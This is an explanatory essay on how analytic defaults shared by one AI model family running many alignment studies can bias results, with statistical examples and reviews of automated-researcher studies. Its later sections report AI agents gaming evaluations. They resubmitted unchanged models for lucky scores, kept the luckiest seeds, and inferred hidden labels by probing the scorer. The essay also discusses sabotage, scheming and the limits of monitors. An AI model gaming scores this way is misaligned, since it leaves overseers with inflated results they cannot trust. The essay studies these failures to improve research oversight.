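# Shared analytic defaults when one AI system runs many alignment studies

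## AI systems that run alignment experiments, and the choices they make by default

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and much of its evidence comes from experiments on language models. Until recently, people designed and analysed nearly all of these experiments. AI agents (language models that can write and run code, search the web and work for hours without help) now do a growing share of the work, and one developer's models may end up running most of the studies on a given question. Human analysts given the same question and data choose different methods and err in different directions, so averaging their results partly cancels their errors. Copies of one model may all choose the same method, which could replace these scattered errors with a single systematic bias that no number of further studies would average away.

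### Measuring whether training reduces deception

An alignment experiment usually tests whether a model has some unwanted tendency, such as deception, or whether an intervention removes it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, define deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressured. Nobody can directly observe what a model privately knows, so to measure deception the experimenter needs a stand-in, such as the answer the model gives to the same question when there is no pressure.

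The experimenter then picks a target model (Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small one), chooses a training method, builds the training data, trains the model, and asks it test questions before and after training. A simple rule can score the answers by comparing each with a fixed key, or a judge model (a second language model) can grade free-form text. The experimenter combines the scores into one number and checks that the model has kept its general abilities, since a model that has lost them may also have stopped lying.

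The *executor* is whoever carries a question through all these steps to a finished result, either a human team or an AI model with its tools and instructions. The executor meets *forks*, points where two or more options are defensible, such as how to handle refusals. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, notes that safety training might make models refuse tasks more often. Suppose that happens here, and an executor asks the model the same 100 questions before and after training. The figures are invented.

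| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 40 | 24 |
| True statements | 50 | 30 |
| Refusals to answer | 10 | 46 |
| False statements as a share of all 100 responses | 40% | 24% |
| False statements as a share of responses that state something | 44% | 44% |

An executor that divides by all responses reports that deception fell by 16 percentage points, while one that leaves out refusals reports no change, because 40 out of 90 and 24 out of 54 are the same fraction. Both choices are defensible. A refusal deceives nobody, so the first rate measures how often users will encounter deception. The second separates honesty from reluctance to answer, which may well be what the person who commissioned the study wanted to know.

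An executor's *analytic default* is the option it usually takes at a fork when nobody has told it what to do. If a model's default is to divide by all responses, every copy that runs this experiment will find a fall of about 16 points.

Another fork comes when the executor has several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and needs one summary figure. Chen and colleagues first compute, for each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

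closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

They then take the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* fractions. Their reason is that a method should improve every benchmark, and a low fraction on any one of them sharply lowers the geometric mean. An ordinary average is just as easy to defend if the benchmarks are noisy, because a single bad result may be an accident. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.55 and the geometric mean is 0.32.

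A *specification* is a complete set of choices, one for each fork in a study. Four forks with two options each (what counts as deception, who scores the answers, how to treat refusals, which average to take) give 16 specifications, and ten such forks give 1,024. A published study typically reports one specification, and an executor with firm defaults will report the same one every time it runs.

A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training data and methods, as the Claude models do. Two models in one family count as different executors, but because their training is so similar, it isn't safe to assume that they choose differently at many forks.

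### How much of the work AI agents do in late 2026

AI laboratories report that their agents can handle whole research tasks, but with uneven success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

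METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, closely examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, which shows how much analytic choices can change a headline number. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

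Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of progress would require speeding up researchers' work by much more, perhaps tenfold, because labour is only one input alongside computing power. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If the figure is even roughly right, researchers cannot be making most of the small decisions themselves.

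AI systems already run some alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude proposed, ran and analysed their own experiments. Chen and colleagues later set Claude to work on ten alignment failures, and the same model checked the agents' code. Cost favours wider use of agents, since Chen and colleagues put an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. These figures don't show what share of all alignment studies one model family runs, but a laboratory that hands its experiments to its own model has already concentrated those experiments in one family.

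People still make the large decisions. At OpenAI, for example, they set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The choices delegated to AI systems are smaller and arise within individual studies. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ, and points out that work which appears crisp is full of judgement calls. If a person only sets the research direction and reads the final report, an agent searching for ways to make a model misbehave must decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret each transcript and how to present the results.

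### What human analysts do with the same data

Social scientists have measured how much such decisions matter when people make them, using *many-analysts studies*, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin; 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and 9 did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, had 164 finance teams test the same hypotheses on the same market data. The results differed substantially, and by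 more than the teams had expected.

Analysts also disagree about studies that were not chosen for being contentious. To address the objection that organisers of such projects pick questions on which analysts are bound to disagree, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, with 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses in all. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 of a standard deviation of the original, and 57% did so within a tolerance four times as wide. Analysts agreed with the original conclusion more often than they reproduced the effect size. Of the reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite.

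*Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026) traces the variation in analysts' results to decisions about cleaning data, selecting variables and choosing models, many of which are legitimate in themselves. Incompetence does not explain the variation, since analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher departed from the original results about as often as the others.

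It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to alignment experiments. Aczel and colleagues found that nearly half of experimental claims held up with every reanalyst, compared with less than a third of observational claims. This is mildly reassuring, because most alignment studies are experiments. But the reanalysts all received finished data. The executor of an alignment experiment also writes the test questions, builds the training set and picks the judge model, so it makes many choices before there is anything to analyse.

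### Why scatter is visible and a common default is not

Comparing the 29 answers about referees shows that the choice of analysis matters. Their spread gives a rough idea of how different one team's answer could have been if another competent team had done the work.

Suppose 29 copies of one model run the deception experiment from the table, each with fresh questions and a fresh training run, and all of them divide by all responses. Their estimates will vary a little by chance and cluster around a fall of 16 points. Agreement between studies is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the studies could have disagreed, and these could not have disagreed about which count to use. A reader could not tell from the 29 estimates that the other count would have given zero. To learn that, someone has to bring in an executor with a different habit, tell the model to count both ways, or test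 it on a case with a known answer.

The error in each study has two components. One is specific to the study and comes from its particular questions and the luck of the training run. The other, the *shared offset*, is the same in every study by that executor or model family. Averaging 100 studies makes the first component about ten times smaller but does not change the second. If the commissioner wanted to know about honesty among the answers the model does give, the average of 100 studies is wrong by the same 16 points as a single study, but its margin of error is much narrower.

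Human researchers' biases don't fully cancel, since they read the same textbooks and want similar things from their data. In the sample of Aczel and colleagues, the original effects averaged 0.73 standard deviations and the reanalyses 0.49. Either the original analysts leaned towards large effects, or the reanalysts leaned towards small ones, or both; in each case a whole group erred in one direction. Bowkis and colleagues likewise list human researchers' shared biases, along with AI agents' shared weights and training data, among the reasons why evidence is correlated. The difference between people and copies of a model is therefore one of degree, and its size has to be measured. Anthropic found that its nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless each received a different starting point, but this finding concerns which methods they tried and doesn't show how similarly they count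 refusals.

### How a default differs from sabotage and from a mistake

Much of the worry about AI-run safety research concerns sabotage, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal and bends the results to suit it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research could mislead people badly even without sabotage. Analytic defaults can do this too. A model that divides by all responses doesn't need a stake in the outcome to do so, and it would make the same choice in a study of crop yields. Monitoring for hidden motives would therefore miss the offset, because a model with good intentions would still produce it.

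Ordinary mistakes also differ from defaults because a reviewer can point to them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Once somebody notices, everyone agrees that the name was wrong, and renaming the file fixes it. A reviewer who opens the deception study, however, finds correct arithmetic, a stated denominator and a sensible reason for it, so the reviewer approves that study and, by the same standard, the next 99. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that rejected any method whose code differed materially from its written description. A check like that catches concealment but passes an openly described default.

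A model's default choices do not necessarily add up to a bias. It might count refusals in a way that makes the training method look better and choose an average that makes it look worse, and the two effects could roughly cancel. With a dozen such choices, the net effect is a sum of effects in both directions, some large and most of them probably small. But the same net effect recurs in every study that makes the same choices, and there is no particular reason for it to be zero.

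The direction of a skew matters more in alignment than in most fields. In much of science, researchers eventually get a result that doesn't fit a skewed body of work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

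## Estimating how much a shared bias costs

A shared offset does little harm when it is small compared with the errors that vary from run to run, but when it is large, most of the studies add almost no information beyond the first.

### The error of one study and the error of an average

Suppose a study estimates how many percentage points a training method takes off a model's deception rate. Its result has three parts:

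estimate = true effect + shared offset + run error

The run error is the part specific to one study. Simpler models of measurement leave the offset out. The basic model in *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) has only a target value and noise that differs between repeats. Li and Ni warn about cases where something shifts every measurement at once, as when one wording of a prompt makes every test question easier. Averaging over more questions does not remove such a shift, and neither does the textbook correction for noise.

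Now average *n* studies by the same executor. Write B for the variance of the offset and E for the variance of the run error (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). If the run errors are independent of each other and of the offset, then

variance of the average = B + E/*n*

More studies reduce the second term towards zero and leave the first alone.

The correlation between two studies' errors, *r*, is the share of a single study's error variance that comes from the offset, so *r* = B / (B + E). Writing V for the whole error variance of one study, B + E, turns the formula into

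variance of the average = V × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* fully independent studies would have variance V/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of studies*, the number of independent studies that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of studies equals *n* when *r* = 0 and falls to 1 when *r* = 1, however large *n* is. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Since (1 − *r*)/*n* can't be negative, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, for example, a thousand studies are worth less than two independent ones.

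B describes the offsets that a commissioner might have ended up with, although any one executor's offset is a fixed number, such as +4 or −3. If the commissioner could draw an executor at random from many competent ones, B would be the variance of their offsets. When a laboratory uses its own model, there is no such draw, so B has to represent how unsure a reader should be about that model's offset, which makes it partly a matter of judgement.

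The formula has worked well on a related problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, the total could not exceed about 2.6 however many models voted, and panels of five already reached 1.96 on average. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent voters.

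Within one model family the correlation can be higher. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judge set-ups to check product labels for online shops, measured 0.53 between judges of the same family. Mixing model families helps less than one might hope, because different families share errors too, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found. All these correlations are between verdicts on single items, so they don't measure *r* for whole alignment studies, but they show that values around 0.5 occur in practice.

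### Twenty-five studies by one executor

In an illustrative example, each study's error has a variance of 25 squared percentage points, so a single study is typically off by about 5 points. If 25 independent analysts each run one study, the variance of the average is 25/25 = 1, and its standard error (the square root of that variance) is 1.0 point.

Suppose instead that one executor runs all 25 studies. Its offset has variance 16 and its run errors have variance 9, so each study is as accurate as before. But the variance of the average is 16 + 9/25 = 16.36, and the standard error is 4.04. The errors of any two studies have a correlation of 16/25 = 0.64, and the 25 studies are about as informative as 1.5 independent ones. Two studies by independent analysts would have a lower standard error, 3.5.

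A reader of the 25 reports doesn't see the shared offset, because it moves all the results together. The results have a standard deviation of about 3, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of 3/√25 = 0.6 and a 95% interval of about 1.2 points either side of the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that interval contains the true effect only about 23% of the time.

| Who runs the studies | Effective number | Actual standard error | Standard error inferred from the spread | How often the "95%" interval is right |
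|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 independent analysts | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| One executor, 25 studies | 1.5 | 4.04 | 0.6 | 23% |
| One executor, 100 studies | 1.55 | 4.01 | 0.3 | 12% |

Quadrupling the work barely improves the estimate, but it halves the width of the interval and makes it about half as likely to contain the true value. The 23% is also an average over the executors that could have been used. The interval contains the true value almost as often as its stated confidence level implies when the executor's offset is close to zero, but almost never when the offset is 4 points.

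The effective number measures only how much the repetition added, so a low one isn't a fault in itself. If larger test sets cut the run variance from 9 to 1, *r* would rise to 0.94 and the 25 studies would count as barely more than one. Their average would still be slightly more accurate than before, because each study would be more precise.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mistake in a safety assessment. In their example, ten papers by AI agents each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on one unproven theory of how models behave, scheming is much more likely than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are correlated. The formula above would still hold, because the variance of an average depends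 only on pairs. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model may care more about the chance that all the papers are wrong together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. The value of *r* can also change. A new model might acquire an ability that all ten papers assumed it lacked, and then they would all fail at once.

### How far human errors cancel

The comparison with 25 independent analysts overstates how independent human analysts are, since they share software defaults, textbooks and hopes. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the precision gained from using many teams. At *r* = 0.1, 25 teams are worth about 7.4 independent ones, no number of teams can be worth more than 10, and the standard error in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.8. A reader who looked only at the spread between teams would report a standard error of 0.95, and the nominal 95% interval would contain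 the true value about 69% of the time.

A correlation of 0.1 is reasonable for human annotators but may be too low for researchers. Kohli estimated that panels of ten annotators, labelling the same sentence pairs as the AI models, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and people labelling sentences have no theory to defend, as researchers sometimes do. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. On that question, *r* must have been far above 0.1 for decades.

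Selective reporting can do as much harm even when errors are independent. Suppose a training method has no effect, and many teams test it, each with a typical error of 5 points. Half of them will find an improvement by luck. If only those teams publish, the published results will average an improvement of about 4 points. They will still scatter as independent results should, but they will share a bias as large as the typical offset of the single executor in the example. An AI executor avoids this if it runs and reports every planned study, and if the people who commissioned the work don't then choose which results to publish.

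So the realistic comparison is between one executor with an unknown offset and a group of people whose errors partly cancel. With *r* = 0.1 and no selective reporting, the error variance is 3.4 for the 25 human teams and B + 0.36 for the single executor. The single executor is therefore more accurate if its offset is typically below about 1.7 points. A well-trained model with sensible habits could have an offset that small, but the 25 studies alone can't show whether it is that small.

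Passing human review is weak evidence that the offset is small. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. The errors reviewers catch may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the errors that remain.

### What a uniform executor does well

Many alignment studies ask which of two methods works better, and here a constant offset does no harm. If the same executor tests methods A and B, then

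measured difference = true difference + (offset for A − offset for B) + run errors

An executor whose habits add 4 points to every result adds 4 points to both methods' results, so the bracket is zero. Two human teams testing one method each would bring two different offsets into the comparison, so using one executor throughout is the better design in this case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends comparing conditions on the same test items because that cancels the noise they share.

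Some errors leave a comparison usable even though they don't cancel exactly. A judge model has a *sensitivity*, the share of truly positive cases that it marks as positive, and a *specificity*, the share of truly negative cases that it marks as negative. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that if both rates are the same for the two methods, the judge only multiplies the true difference between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 14, so the better method still comes out ahead.

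A known offset can also be subtracted. For judge error, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge in the last paragraph marks 62% of answers as honest, the true figure is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7, or 60%. In practice, somebody has to estimate the two rates from examples with trusted labels, and uncertainty in those estimates makes the result uncertain too.

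The equivalent for a whole executor is to give it studies whose correct results were set in advance and measure how far off its results are. Suppose this measures the offset in the 25-study example with a standard error of 1 point. Subtracting the measured offset reduces the variance of the average from 16.36 to 1.36 and its standard error from 4.04 to 1.2, which is lower than the 1.8 for the 25 human teams. One measurement also serves every study by that executor, whereas 25 teams with different habits would need 25 measurements. This is probably the strongest argument for uniformity, but it holds only if the offset is the same in the test as in the real studies.

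### When the offset depends on the method

An analytic default often affects two methods differently, even when an executor applies it identically to both. In the invented deception study, one training method left 24 false statements, 30 true ones and 46 refusals per 100 questions. If a rival method leaves 30 false statements, 60 true ones and 10 refusals, an executor that divides by all responses finds deception rates of 24% and 30%, and recommends the first method. An executor that leaves out refusals finds 44% and 33%, and recommends the second.

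Li and Ni found reversals like this in real data. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points when it contained two. An executor that always includes two examples would name Qwen2-1.5B the winner in every study, while one that never includes any would always name Llama-3.2-3B.

Refusal training is a particularly awkward case because judge models tend to rate refusals more favourably than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two AI judges compare nearly 50,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had voted. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3 70B. The gap is partly due to the AI judges declaring fewer ties. After adjusting for answer length and other features,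 Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds lowered an answer's win rate by 32 points with users but only 12 with GPT-4o. Refusing for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, lowered it by about 20 points with both, so GPT-4o's leniency was specific to ethical refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) links a related weakness in safety classifiers to training data in which refusals are almost never labelled "harmful".

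Suppose GPT-4o compares the two methods from the deception example, scoring each by how often its answers beat those of a fixed rival model. Assume also that the refusals are ethical refusals and that Pasch's 20-point leniency carries over. The first method produces 36 more refusals per 100 answers than the second, so it gains about 7 points (0.36 × 20) that human raters would not have given it. The judge, its instructions and the executor are the same for both methods, and repeating the comparison does not remove the 7 points. Pasch takes no side on whether users or judges are right about refusals, and someone who cares mainly about preventing harm may prefer the judge's scoring. But a study presented as measuring what users want would be wrong by about 7 points.

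A judge that looks accurate overall can still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether the models made up facts. It agreed with a reference rater (another language model) on 92% of a balanced sample, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another, although these rates rest on few cases. On 300 matched cases, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of made-up facts by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt, based on the scorer's labels. Based on the reference rater's labels, the rise was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Another comparison in the same data gave almost the same result with both sets of labels,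 at −16.3 and −16.7 points. The scorer's errors can therefore cancel out, but its overall accuracy doesn't show in which comparisons they do.

A shared bias is most likely to distort a comparison when the real difference is small. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three AI judges assessed code fixes by 35 coding agents for 250 real software issues, with each project's own tests as the reference. The judges ranked the agents roughly as the tests did, but for the same issue they accepted failed fixes from strong agents more often than failed fixes from weak ones. Across 20 comparisons between an older and a newer version, this error favored the newer version by an average of 6.8 points. The judges' general inaccuracy made the real differences look smaller, which offset part of this error and left a net bias of 2.8 points. Half of the real differences were below 5 points. In one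 case the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6.

Subtraction can make this worse if the correction uses error rates from a different version. When Li measured the judges' error rates on the older version and used them to correct the newer one's score, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by a small number, which undoes the general shrinkage but also multiplies any error that differs between versions. One judge typically accepted about 90% of working fixes and 66% of failed ones, so the correction divides by the difference, roughly 0.25, and makes that part of the error four times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the broader point that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, since a correction may not fit both equally well.

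The remedy is to measure the error separately for each method. In a constructed example by Arawjo, new style rules improve an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also make it shorter, and the judge's scores favor longer feedback. Those scores show no benefit (−0.08 points), even though they agree closely with human scores overall. A person, who doesn't need to know that length is the problem, then scores 15 randomly chosen items from each version. Using these scores to correct the judge's gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. For refusal training, the equivalent would be to have people rate a random sample of the model's answers, including refusals, from before and after training.

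## Listing the choices left to the AI in an alignment experiment

Someone has to notice that the executor had a choice about how to handle refusals before anyone can count them both ways or have people rate a sample. Many of an executor's choices are missing from its report, so a reviewer has to look for them in the code and the logs.

### Drawing up the list

The simplest way to find the choices is to follow the experiment from question to conclusion and ask, at each step, what else a competent researcher might have done. Published lists help with the steps that are easy to overlook. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogues the choices that arise when AI models are the subjects of an experiment, from the wording of prompts to the rule for retrying failed requests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, listed 29 analytic choices before measuring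 how the software built around a model changes its scores on safety tests. A language model can also draft a list. The reviewer then marks who makes each choice, because the AI's defaults matter only where whoever commissioned the study has left the choice open.

For the deception study, the main forks are these:

| Fork | Two defensible options | Where the choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Multiple choice, or answers in the model's own words | Prompt templates and logged requests |
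| Judge model and threshold | Count an answer as deceptive from 5 on a 10-point scale, or from 7 | Judge's name and instructions, and the cut-off in the scoring code |
| Incoherent answers | Count them as failures, or drop them | The code that reads answers, and the gap between answers logged and answers scored |
| Refusals | Keep them in the total, or leave them out | The denominator in the scoring code |
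| Temperature and samples | One answer at temperature 0, or ten at temperature 1 | Settings sent with each request |
| Seeds | One training run, or the average of five | Configuration files and the number of runs in the logs |
| Baseline | The untrained model as it stands, or with an instruction to be honest | Runs and hours spent on each method |
| Statistical test | Treat every answer as independent, or group answers by question | Analysis script |
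| Verdict | Any significant fall counts, or only a fall of 5 points or more | Final report, compared with any plan written beforehand |

Code shows which option the executor took, while logs show what else it tried. Vaccaro notes that papers seldom mention the prompts and models that researchers tested and abandoned, and proposes a form for disclosing them. Abandoned attempts are easier to recover when the executor is an AI, because agents' logs record failed ideas and dead ends by default, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Choices that nobody wrote down are the hardest to find. For example, if the code doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies, and it appears in neither the script nor the report.

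### How scoring choices move the result

In the running example, training cut false statements from 40 to 24 per 100 questions and raised refusals from 10 to 46. A multiple-choice test leaves little room to refuse, so most of those refusals would become true or false answers, and the 16-point fall in false statements might disappear. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models resisted agreeing with a user's stated opinion 34% of the time in multiple choice and 53% of the time in open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57% to 42%) but lower in open-ended answers (60% to 75%). The multiple-choice answers were scored with an answer key and the open-ended ones by a judge model, so the gap between formats reflects the scoring as well as the question format.

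The prompts also determine which kind of deception the study measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on the ten alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. An executor that always tests the same kind could report a general fall in deception when the result holds only for that kind.

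The judge's threshold can matter as much. Suppose 16 of the 46 refusals after training claim ignorance of something the model knows, none of the 10 refusals before training did, and the judge scores such answers 5 out of 10 for deception. The deception rate then falls from 40% to 24% if the threshold is 7, but stays at 40% if it is 5.

Cruder scoring rules can cause larger errors. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Compared with a judge model, that method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings; in one, a change of −14.2 points became +3.6. Elsewhere in the project, a faulty text-matching rule produced a spurious gap of 48 points. Gringras found the fault by reading raw answers next to their scores, which is probably the most useful check a reviewer can make.

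Incoherent answers tend to make a model look safe, since a judge finds nothing harmful in babble. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore marked an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct. Answers that the scoring code can't read pose a similar problem. Gringras found that letting Gemini 3 Pro work in steps with simple tools lowered its safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out.

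The treatment of refusals had a much larger effect in one of Chen and colleagues' additional experiments. Twelve agents spent a week making GLM-4-32B, an open model, safer on ten measures at once, and the rules disqualified any version that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original. The best qualifying version scored 21.6 on the combined safety measure, while the best disqualified version scored 48.0. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 disqualifications. An executor that left out this rule would have reported more than twice the improvement.

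### Sampling, baselines and verdicts

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, it gives more or less its most likely answer every time. If training lowers the chance of a lie on a yes-or-no question from 55% to 45%, a test at temperature 0 shows a change from always lying to never lying. If the chance falls from 45% to 30%, the same test shows no change. The number of samples per question can also affect the result, depending on how the executor combines them. If a model has a 10% chance of lying each time it answers a question, it has a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten tries, so counting the questions on which it ever lied gives a very different result from counting those on which it usually lied.

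Seeds set the random elements of training, so two runs of the same method can give different results. If a method has no effect and its measured change typically varies by 5 points between runs, the best of ten runs will show an improvement of nearly 8 points on average. Reporting only the best run isn't defensible, but agents tend towards it. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance.

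A neglected baseline makes whatever the study compares with it look better than it should. One of the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' paper cites an experiment in which simply instructing models to be honest improved their honesty by about 9 to 12 points. If that held in the running example, only 4 to 7 of the 16 points gained would be due to the training. An executor that habitually compares against the untrained model with no instruction would attribute all 16 to the training.

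The choice of statistical test mostly affects how certain the result looks. With ten answers to each of 100 questions, a deception rate of 40% has a standard error of 1.5 points if all 1,000 answers are treated as independent. If the model nearly always answers a given question the same way, the true standard error is close to 4.9 points. An executor that ignores the grouping by question will report effects that are only noise.

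The same numbers can support different conclusions. In Gringras's results, letting models work in steps with tools lowered safety by 0.8 points overall, a drop that was statistically significant but also small enough to pass a test, planned in advance, for practical equivalence to no change. Chen and colleagues' capability check is lenient. A method fails only if the confidence interval for the trained model lies entirely below the interval for the original, which generally requires a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged. They write in the blog version that the reported method "preserves general capability" and in the paper that it "largely preserves"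 it.

Several such choices together can reverse a conclusion. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The versions also differed in the models and questions they used, so part of that range reflects real differences between cases. Other findings barely depend on these choices. Gringras found that splitting a question into parts and sending each to a separate call lowered measured safety in all 18 versions of the main analysis. A list of choices therefore shows where a result could change, but someone still has to measure whether it does.

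### The weak-to-strong study

Anthropic has published two large studies run by AI agents, which it calls *automated alignment researchers* (AARs). One, which Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels training data for a larger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model labeled which of two chat replies was better, and the agents tried to get the best performance from the larger model despite the small model's mistakes.

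The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels reaches 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97. In the actual study, two of the human authors recovered 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods, and the agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison doesn't show what people would have achieved with equal effort, particularly since the agents were free to invent new methods and started with the human code.

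People chose the models, the data and the measure, and kept the correct labels on a separate server. The agents chose the training methods, the experiments along the way and the number of attempts. With unlimited submissions, some agents tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test agents' methods on entirely new data.

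According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues call this successful generalisation because most hand-tuned baselines reached only about 0.2, while The Decoder calls it a mixed picture. Wen and colleagues could have settled the question by writing down a threshold for success beforehand.

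Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original tests, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. This test also involved a design choice, since the team had the model choose between replies with a single letter and didn't try letting it reason first. They suspect that this choice explains the failure, so it is still unclear whether the method works at that scale.

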